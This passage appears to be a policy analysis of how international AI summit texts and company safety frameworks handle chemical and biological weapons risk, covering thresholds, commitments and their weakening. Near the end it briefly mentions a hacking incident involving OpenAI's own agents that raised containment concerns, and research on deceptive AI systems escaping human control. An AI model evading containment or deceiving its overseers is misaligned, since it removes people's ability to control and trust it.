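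The ministers were concerned about models that could "meaningfully assist" an attacker, which excludes trivial help such as repeating a school textbook. They did not define how much help is meaningful or name a baseline for measuring uplift. One assessor could therefore count a model that saves a trained chemist two weeks of reading, while another might count only a model that enables a beginner to do work he would otherwise have failed at. The help does not have to result in a finished weapon, because the ministers wrote of assistance "in advancing" the work.

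The governments said that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability, but took no position on whether any model had it as of May 2024. This wording was easier to defend than the roundtable summary from Bletchley, in which Britain had claimed that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made such attacks slightly easier.

Resolution 1540 uses the term "non-state actors", and the ministers probably took "means of delivery" from it as well. The ministers don't define means of delivery, but in the resolution the Security Council defined it as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry these weapons. That definition is narrow. It would not cover the method members of Aum Shinrikyo used on the Tokyo subway, where they released nerve agent by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. Advice on such a method would still be assistance with "use", so the narrow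 definition may not matter much.

The ministers listed development, production, acquisition and use. Compared with the G7 code, they added production and dropped "design", which is part of development anyway. They left out stockpiling, which both conventions ban, and transfer to others. A model that helped with either would usually also be helping with acquisition or use.

The ministers then affirm "the continuing importance of acting consistently with relevant international law", and cite the CWC, the BWC, Resolution 1540 and human rights law. Neither the Bletchley governments nor the G7 leaders had cited any of the three weapons instruments. The ministers are referring to duties states already have, "in accordance with each state's obligations". That qualification matters for at least one signatory of the statement, Israel, which is a party to neither convention.

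The ministers leave state weapons programmes out of their description of the risk and describe AI assistance as a danger only when private actors receive it. Yet governments have run by far the largest chemical and biological weapons programmes, and the two conventions exist mainly to stop them. The ministers may have thought that a state with its own laboratories has less to gain from an AI model, or may not have wanted to describe one another as potential violators. Elsewhere in the statement, they limit their role in managing risks to "commercially or publicly available" models, which excludes models that governments build for their own use.

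The Seoul list also omits nuclear and radiological weapons. All seven G7 governments signed at Seoul, and they had named all four CBRN categories seven months earlier, so they had no general objection to naming them. The signatories have not explained the narrower list. Nuclear weapons need scarce and closely guarded materials, so a lack of expert advice is less of an obstacle to building them, but this is not true of radiological weapons.

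In paragraph 1.3, the ministers call only for "multilateral discussion". They write about working with developers on safeguards in the next paragraph, but that paragraph concerns systems that evade human oversight or act with a high degree of independence.

### The leaders' texts and the missing Chinese signature

A day earlier, the leaders of ten countries and the EU had been much less specific. The UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) refers to "the broad range of risks from AI" without listing any. It does not use the words "chemical", "biological" or "weapon", or mention the treaties. Its closest reference to the subject is the leaders' promise to keep supporting the practical use of the G7 code, which has a CBRN clause.

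The annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is about research. The leaders suggest that their institutes could share information about what models can do, create evaluations and data sets together, and monitor safety incidents. Scientists could apply this work to biological misuse, which the leaders don't mention.

The lists in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) show that every government that adopted the leaders' two texts also signed the ministerial one, so unwillingness to name the weapons can't explain the leaders' vagueness. A division of labour is more likely. The leaders issued nine short paragraphs on safety, innovation and inclusivity in general, and the ministers, who said they wanted "actionable items", filled in the detail. The ministerial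 text also complicates the idea, plausible after Bletchley, that only a small circle of like-minded countries could be explicit, because the larger and more varied group, which included India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Rwanda, produced the more explicit text.

China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, took part in the talks but did not sign the ministerial statement, as The Independent and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. The UK government said it looked forward to "continued engagement" with China but did not explain the missing signature, and neither the hosts nor China appears to have given a reason since. China belongs to both conventions and voted for Resolution 1540, so the missing signature is not a sign that it disputes the bans.

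### The promise of shared thresholds

The only promise with a date is in paragraph W3 of the ministerial statement. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without suitable safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They have "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

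This is a weak promise because the ministers did not commit to agreeing on a threshold or to applying the same one in every country. A group of governments could have met the wording by circulating a discussion paper in January 2025.

The UK government's publicity was bolder than the statement itself. It announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and mentioned biological and chemical weapons in its opening summary. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* described the promise as "collectively agreeing" on thresholds, but also criticised the statement because it "lacked specificity".

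### What happened before the Paris summit

The OECD did the most visible work on risk thresholds. In July 2024 it opened a *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, citing Seoul as one of several reasons for the new interest in thresholds, and 45 people or organisations responded. It then ran an expert survey with researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research body. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 379 experts were invited to respond to 98 statements and 166 took part. The statements concerned the design of thresholds in general, such as who should set them and what should happen when a model crosses one, and did not cover how much help with a pathogen would be too much.

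Government AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from the American standards agency NIST, the agenda covered synthetic content, model testing and risk assessment. In their first joint test, the institutes tested general academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Chemical and biological security came up only in connection with a new US government taskforce.

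The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) mentions thresholds only as an example of something an assessor might compare a risk against. It sets no thresholds, names no weapons, and leaves each member free to carry out and adapt its own assessments.

A conference for developers and researchers followed in the same area on 21 and 22 November. The British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited about 100 people. In its call for submissions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the UK AI Security Institute asked how thresholds for intolerable risk could be improved and checked, and "Who should set thresholds and why?" That question was evidently still open six months after Donelan had said countries would set some of them. The UK Government later described the event as a closed one, primarily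 for the companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so its main subject was the companies' own thresholds.

The last event before the deadline was a two-hour session near Paris on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), mentioned the Seoul ministers' "ambition to identify thresholds" alongside the OECD's own survey and the thresholds of leading developers. Speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's nuclear agency, among others. The organisers' account, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposes no threshold and ends with open questions about measurement, coordination and what to do when a model crosses one.

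None of this was a proposal from the 27 governments and the EU. Officials may have exchanged drafts privately, and if they did, the OECD's work gave them useful material. But the statement that about 60 countries endorsed in Paris the following week does not mention chemical or biological weapons, so it sets no threshold for them.

The position had not changed by August 2025, when Schuett and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". Some governments had by then set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model, but these don't measure whether the model can help anyone make a weapon. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties from 10^25 operations, and the American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, used 10^26.

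Evidence from 2026 also suggests, though less directly, that governments had not yet agreed on a threshold for chemical and biological misuse, the most discussed of the extreme risks. If they had, the Swiss motions on minimum standards for extreme risks and the Bridgetown appeal for a common framework would be odd.

### Why is a threshold hard to agree on?

Other industries do have precise limits. American aviation rules cap the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight hour. Some participants at the Paris session doubted that anyone could set a similar figure for frontier AI, because the systems are new, change constantly and have many uses, and there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also young when people first discussed thresholds for it.

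The same invented model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. If governments decided to tolerate no more than one additional successful attack every ten years, whether the model met that limit would depend on how many people tried. With 100 people trying each year, it would add an expected four attacks per decade and exceed the limit. With only five, it would add an expected one every 50 years and stay within it. The test result is the same in both cases, and nobody knows how many people would try.

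Governments could avoid that calculation by using a capability threshold, which depends on what the model can do. They would then need a way to decide when help becomes "meaningful". Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that capability thresholds are hard to set because of the limits of current evaluations (1.21) and the lack of agreed threat models, or accounts of how harm would occur (1.06). Much of the existing work on threat models is not public.

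Better measurement would not settle every question about thresholds. At a meeting of OECD experts in November 2024, some participants distinguished the level of risk, which researchers can study, from the level a society is willing to tolerate, which is a value judgement (OECD, 2025). Others doubted whether thresholds were always the right tool. They suggested that a speed limit makes sense because danger rises substantially above a certain speed. If models become helpful to attackers only gradually, any threshold will look arbitrary, and a government whose companies are close to it has an interest in where it is set.

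Still, a threshold does not have to be a number, and the surveyed experts only moderately favoured quantitative ones (0.62). In March 2024, two months before Seoul, a group of Western and Chinese researchers proposed that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate either convention. The ministers' sentence about meaningful assistance is also close to a worded threshold. Both lack a test for whether a model has reached the limit, and the ministers did not say what should happen if one did. The experts' average score was zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release.

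### Were company thresholds the better route?

The companies at Seoul had also promised to define their own thresholds by the same deadline, and several did. This may have been the more realistic way to get a working limit. A developer has access to its model during training, employs many of the relevant specialists and can revise its policy without consulting 27 other parties. Quick revision matters because the surveyed experts wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), meaning frequently updated. Participants at the Paris session also noticed that developers were often setting thresholds for the same CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. Some agreement on which dangers to watch had therefore emerged without a government text, though participants warned that it could also be groupthink.

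The experts in the survey nevertheless rejected leaving the job to companies, even temporarily:

| Who should set thresholds? | Average score (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

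They worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and expected that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). The OECD said that no one can enforce the companies' commitments. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Computer Weekly that it was "vital to get international agreement" on where development becomes unacceptably dangerous.

The survey shows what experts preferred, but a panel of the kind they favoured might have taken years to agree on anything. Only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in private companies, and the researchers acknowledged that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Company thresholds were worth having because the only practical alternative in February 2025 was no thresholds, but they left each company to decide how much risk other people should bear.

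Company thresholds would be more useful to governments if developers reported when a model crossed one. Respondents outside the private sector strongly supported reporting this to an independent public body (1.33), while private-sector respondents supported it much less (0.50).

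## What did companies promise at Seoul, and what have they published since?

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments do not mention chemical or biological weapons, but eleven of the twelve frameworks that signatories had published by December 2025 cover biological weapons, and nine of those eleven also cover chemical weapons.

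Companies have followed through less on their promise to stop. Only six of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting both development and release. Anthropic, which published the first such framework, withdrew its unconditional version of the promise in February 2026.

### The eight commitments

In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, the companies make eight numbered commitments:

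- **I.** Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release, and take account of how well its safeguards work.
- **II.** Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them.
- **III.** Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds.
- **IV.** Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all.
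- **V.** Keep investing in their ability to do all this.
- **VI.** Adhere to commitments I to V, and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources this requires.
- **VII.** Be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- **VIII.** Explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks and the company's adherence to its framework.

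The companies do not define "severe risks", so each one chooses which dangers to cover and how much danger is too much. Under commitment II, however, a company should take advice on its thresholds from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". It should also explain how it set those thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

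Commitment IV is the strongest promise in any of the summit texts, but a company does not automatically have to stop when its model reaches a threshold. If a company finds that its model could explain how to make a nerve agent, it may add filters, judge that the remaining risk is low enough, and release the model. It has to stop only if no available safeguard would reduce the risk far enough. The company makes all these judgements itself and does not need anyone else's agreement.

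The companies come closest to mentioning weapons in commitment II, which says that thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". The signatories have their headquarters in the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, which all belong to both the BWC and the CWC. The sentence therefore plausibly covers the two conventions, though the companies could equally have meant human rights treaties.

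Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary promises were enough, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

### Who has published a framework?

The companies' deadline was the Paris summit. On 7 February 2025, three days before it opened, the UK government added four companies to the list on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page, bringing the total to 20. The additions were Magic and NVIDIA from the United States and 01.AI and Minimax from China.

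METR dates the first version of its list of published frameworks to 8 February 2025 and names eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These names may be incomplete, because METR introduces them with "including". An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from before OpenAI revised its framework that April, adds Cohere, Magic and Naver. It marks xAI's framework as a draft and lists NVIDIA among the companies that had published nothing, so xAI met the deadline only with a draft and NVIDIA missed it.

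By December 2025, both had published final versions. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* then listed twelve companies with frameworks and six with none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

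Every signatory promised to publish a framework by a fixed date. A company without a frontier model might argue that the commitments barely apply to it, since they cover only frontier AI. That is a reasonable excuse for not testing a small model for nerve agent advice, but a weaker one for not publishing a framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, and according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from them. The deadline probably mattered more to the other companies. In August 2024 METR's comparison covered three frameworks, and six months later its list had at least eight. Some of these companies may have been copying competitors or preparing for regulation, but the timing suggests that the promise had some effect.

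None of the three Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025. Chinese companies have made similar promises elsewhere. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes commitments that 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. These companies promised to assess safety before release and to keep testing afterwards. A revised version in July 2025 added a reference to abuse "in frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse.

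The closest Chinese equivalent to a company threshold comes from a non-profit, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a social enterprise, Concordia AI. In July 2025 they published a framework for developers to adopt, and one of its "red lines" is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents.

Existing frameworks vary widely in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve, with a median of about 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would still have scored only 54%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had since published fuller frameworks, but these still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear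 statement of who decides.

Commitment VI, on roles and resources, is particularly hard to check from outside. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July 2026 disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### What are the chemical and biological thresholds?

Anthropic's thresholds in the table below come from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026. The others come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed their wording since.

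| Company and level | Who is helped | To do what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters on questions and answers, vetted access, searches for ways around the safeguards, security controls |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team, for example with recent PhDs | Develop and use a novel weapon as harmful as COVID-19, with the model replacing world-leading specialists | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use; advice to policymakers |
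| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before release; security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or make a biological one without human help | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Mitigations; conditions for halting release and development |
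| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill; well-resourced experts | Use known medium-impact weapons; for experts, make high-impact or novel biological ones | Development stops if the risk is critical and Meta cannot mitigate it |
| xAI | Malicious users | Make CBRN weapons, with heavy reliance on benchmark scores | Conditions for halting release, but not development |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Someone with only introductory biology; designers of novel weapons | Develop a biological weapon, or design a much more damaging one | Stronger safeguards; conditions for halting release and development |
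| Naver (South Korea) | No capability threshold | "Biochemical weaponization" is an example of misuse | Conditions for halting release, but not development |

The companies largely agree on which attackers to worry about. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and G42 each have a threshold for people with limited training, followed by one for experts who want to do something new. Microsoft covers both groups on a four-level scale, from a model that only repeats public information to one that greatly helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat. Google DeepMind instead classifies attackers by their resources.

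The companies say much less about how much help is too much. Anthropic uses the word "significantly" and OpenAI uses "meaningful", which are hardly more precise than the ministers' "meaningfully assist". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, points out that OpenAI's High threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 100 novices tried each year, the lower figure would mean an average of one success a century, and the higher would mean 100 a year.

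The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its model with the best AI models of 2023. Two companies could therefore test identical models and reach different conclusions, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and would be part of Anthropic's baseline, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind would count what it adds as part of the uplift.

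### Chemical weapons and the treaties

None of the companies in the table has a separate threshold for chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI combine them with biological weapons, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon group all four CBRN categories. G42 and Magic name only biological threats.

Chemical weapons matter mainly at the lower levels. Anthropic limits its CB-2 level to weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, which a chemical attack seems unlikely to do. OpenAI's example of a Critical threat is a new biological agent, and both of Meta's higher categories are biological. A model that helped a skilled team invent a nerve agent might therefore never reach a company's top level.

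A contagious disease can kill far more people than a chemical weapon, so biology deserves the higher level. But a joint threshold could hide a weakness in testing. If a company runs ten biological tests and one chemical test, someone who sees only the final rating cannot tell how carefully it tested for chemical risks. That could matter with a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which succeeded only with a chemical weapon.

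The thresholds METR quotes also mention neither the treaty banning chemical weapons nor the one banning biological weapons. Anthropic's current thresholds and its rules on reporting and governance don't mention them either. Anthropic refers instead to California law and RAND's scale of security levels, and OpenAI refers to an American list of dangerous pathogens. The companies may have considered the treaties privately, and the omission doesn't show whether their thresholds match what the treaties prohibit.

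### When did the thresholds take effect?

Anthropic was the first company to act on one of its own thresholds, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025), the company tightened internal security against theft of the model's weights and added measures aimed narrowly at CBRN weapons.

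This was a precaution, because test results did not prove that the model had reached the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule it out. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of how far the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, along with virology questions, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and sessions with expert testers. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks online, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

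Both companies thus lean towards stronger safeguards when they are uncertain about the risk. This is sensible, because the tests are imperfect and the harm could be irreversible. It also means a threshold can take effect without anyone having shown that a model gives a real attacker much uplift.

The evidence grew stronger in 2026. In February, Anthropic replaced its CBRN levels with CB-1 and CB-2, which leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its assessments, describes Claude Mythos Preview as having "likely crossed" CB-1, because it could give specific advice that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, a less expensive model, the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

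The finding on CB-2 is less certain. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, reported in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic had reworded CB-2 only weeks earlier. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* compares the two versions. The older one concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new one, in force since 26 May, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification and says on its website that the new wording better tracks the danger the company has in mind.

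Even so, Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 without safeguards sounds rather like the older threshold. The model might have crossed CB-2 if the company had not changed the wording, though only someone with the full results could say. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to run more trials with human participants. MCNAIR was not aware of any new automated CB-2 test that the company had introduced since May.

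OpenAI's testing of its latest biology model shows how a company turns a threshold written in words into a score. GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, uses the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, compared with 29.2% for Astra. To estimate what safety training might be hiding, OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer and arrived at a score of 85%, above its indicative level of 80% for High.

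After that adjustment, the model exceeded the High level on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept its rating at High. The safeguard is mostly control over who can use the model. OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations, which must restrict access and have qualified people review its output before it informs experiments or important decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine whether a model could cause biological harm. A knowledge score cannot measure how many novices would succeed, which is what the High threshold is meant to capture.

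In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework behind these ratings after Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Did Google break its promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, labelled "experimental", without publishing a safety report. It published a short report in April and added detail later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to how little Google had disclosed about the role of outside testers.

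Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models go through rigorous safety checks and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

Google has a fair defence in the text of the commitments. Signatories must assess a model before deploying it, and Google said it had safety checks in place. They must also report publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations, but the commitments set no deadline. Under Commitment VIII, companies agreed to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that they are not.

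The parliamentarians had a stronger case on the purpose of the commitments than on their wording. Anyone could use the model for weeks before Google published a safety report, and the "experimental" label does nothing to prevent misuse. If the model had been able to help someone make a biological weapon, a report in late April would have come too late to be of much use. The G7 code is clearer about timing because it ties publication to each significant new release. Google therefore fell short of good practice, but the letter did not establish a clear breach of the Seoul text.

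### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

The case against Anthropic is stronger. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, Anthropic could release a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place, regardless of what its competitors did. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that rule with a list of its own plans and a separate list of industry-wide recommendations that it said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

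Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The main reason given in the policy is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

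In commitment IV, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic has kept thresholds and safeguards and remains free to pause, but it no longer promises to stop in every such case.

Anthropic's best defence is in the opening paragraph of the commitments, where the companies say that their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" may evolve if they publicly explain the reasons, as Anthropic did. The more natural reading is that this allows new methods for reaching the same goals, and on that reading the change conflicts with commitment IV. On a more generous reading, the companies can change anything in the eight paragraphs, including the promise to stop, but the commitments would then have almost no content, since a company could abandon any of them by publicly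 explaining why.

For known chemical and biological weapons, the practical effect has so far been small. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to keep meeting its recommendation that small groups should not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it commits to doing is wider for novel weapons. It recommends that developers at CB-2 make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. It plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, covering more kinds of use, but does not promise to meet the higher standard alone.

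The company still promises to delay development or release if it has a clear lead over its competitors. But the promise covers only "highly capable" models, which the company defines by their ability to automate AI research, so reaching CB-2 would not be enough to trigger a delay. Its minimum requirement for outside review of its risk reports depends on the same definition.

The Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the change. OpenAI had made its safeguards depend on competitors before Anthropic did, when in April 2025 it reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Several other companies never adopted the full promise. In METR's comparison, Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting release but not development,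 Magic and NVIDIA had conditions for halting development but not release, and Cohere had neither.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Those decisions followed a hacking incident involving its own agents and concerned the models' behaviour and containment. None of the signatories appears to have announced that it withheld a model because of chemical or biological risk, so this part of commitment IV remains untested.

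## Why do the Paris and New Delhi declarations not mention these weapons?

France and India, which hosted the summits of February 2025 and February 2026, do not appear to have explained why the two declarations leave out chemical and biological weapons. Both countries had signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which mentions these weapons. The drafts that have become public do not mention them either, so negotiators did not remove such language in the final days. The hosts most likely wanted summits about access to AI and its economic benefits, and a text that as many governments as possible could endorse.

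### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers safety in three sentences. It says that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". The signatories also promise to keep working on transparency and addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", such as disinformation. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement.

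The signatories do refer to initiatives that are indirectly connected to biological weapons. The companies' commitments at Seoul led to safety frameworks, most of which cover such weapons. The signatories also list the G7's Hiroshima Process among existing initiatives, and its code of conduct has a CBRN clause. But they refer to these initiatives only as a whole, without mentioning specific provisions.

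The declarations are just as general about law. They mention international laws "including humanitarian law and human rights law", but not the BWC, the CWC or Resolution 1540. Humanitarian law regulates armed conflict, so it forbids armies to use chemical and biological weapons but has little bearing on a private person who tries to make one in peacetime.

A note limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", but this does not explain the omission well. The note excludes military systems, and a commercial chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent is a civil system used for a crime. The drafters also wrote that the limit follows "the approach of previous Summits", and ministers at one of those summits had named the weapons.

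Most of the Paris statement concerns other subjects. Nine countries, including France, Germany, India and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI in the public interest. The signatories planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and noted that the summit was the first to discuss AI's energy use.

### The New Delhi Declaration

A year later, governments wrote even less about danger. One of the seven thematic parts of the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". There, governments write that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation" while promoting the public interest.

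The governments give no example of "security aspects", which could refer to a pathogen, a cyberattack or the theft of a model. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, but it never uses "risk", "safety" or "harm" and does not mention any weapons treaty.

According to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026), the New Delhi declaration struck a cautious tone on risks ranging from misinformation to "the creation of devastating new pathogens", but the pathogen example came from AFP, not the declaration.

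The governments did support one practical project on security, the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of technical resources, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. It could include tests for biological misuse, but the governments do not say that it should. Their reliance on voluntary measures by industry also looked riskier within days, when Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause.

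The companies' own promises at New Delhi were about how people use AI and how well it works for them. Under the first of two commitments described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies are to produce evidence on AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, they and governments are to develop data sets and benchmarks for under-represented languages and cultures, with "flexibility" in how each evaluates its models.

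Either commitment could incidentally produce evidence about misuse. Usage data might show that people were asking for help with dangerous experiments, although anonymised totals would probably hide a handful of such requests. Testing in more languages might show that a model refuses a question about nerve agents in English but answers it in another language. However, the companies promised to test whether models are useful in those languages and did not mention safeguards.

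### What do the drafts show?

The draft in *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, is dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before the Paris summit opened. Its paragraph on safety is identical to the one governments later endorsed. The same paragraph appears in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a version that officials in Brussels sent to member states on 7 February. The drafters changed other passages. For example, the February version has a sentence about "mapping" existing areas of AI governance that is in neither the January draft nor the final text. Neither draft mentions chemical or biological risk.

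Fewer records are available for the New Delhi declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that member states received on 10 February, and its section on security is identical to the final one. In the eleven days before publication, the negotiators corrected some grammar and changed almost nothing else. But the Council labelled this draft "revised", so there was an earlier one, which does not appear to be public.

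Drafts of the Paris declaration from before 30 January 2025 could therefore have mentioned these weapons, as could drafts of the New Delhi declaration from before 10 February 2026. Nobody involved has said that they did. If a government tried and failed to keep such language, it did so before those dates and did not publicize it.

The best clue to French thinking comes from Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. She may have been thinking mainly of systems that escape human control, since the article contrasts her remark with research on deceptive AI behaviour. Even so, an organiser with that view of catastrophic risk was unlikely to press for a paragraph on pathogens.

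### Who signed, and what reasons did they give?

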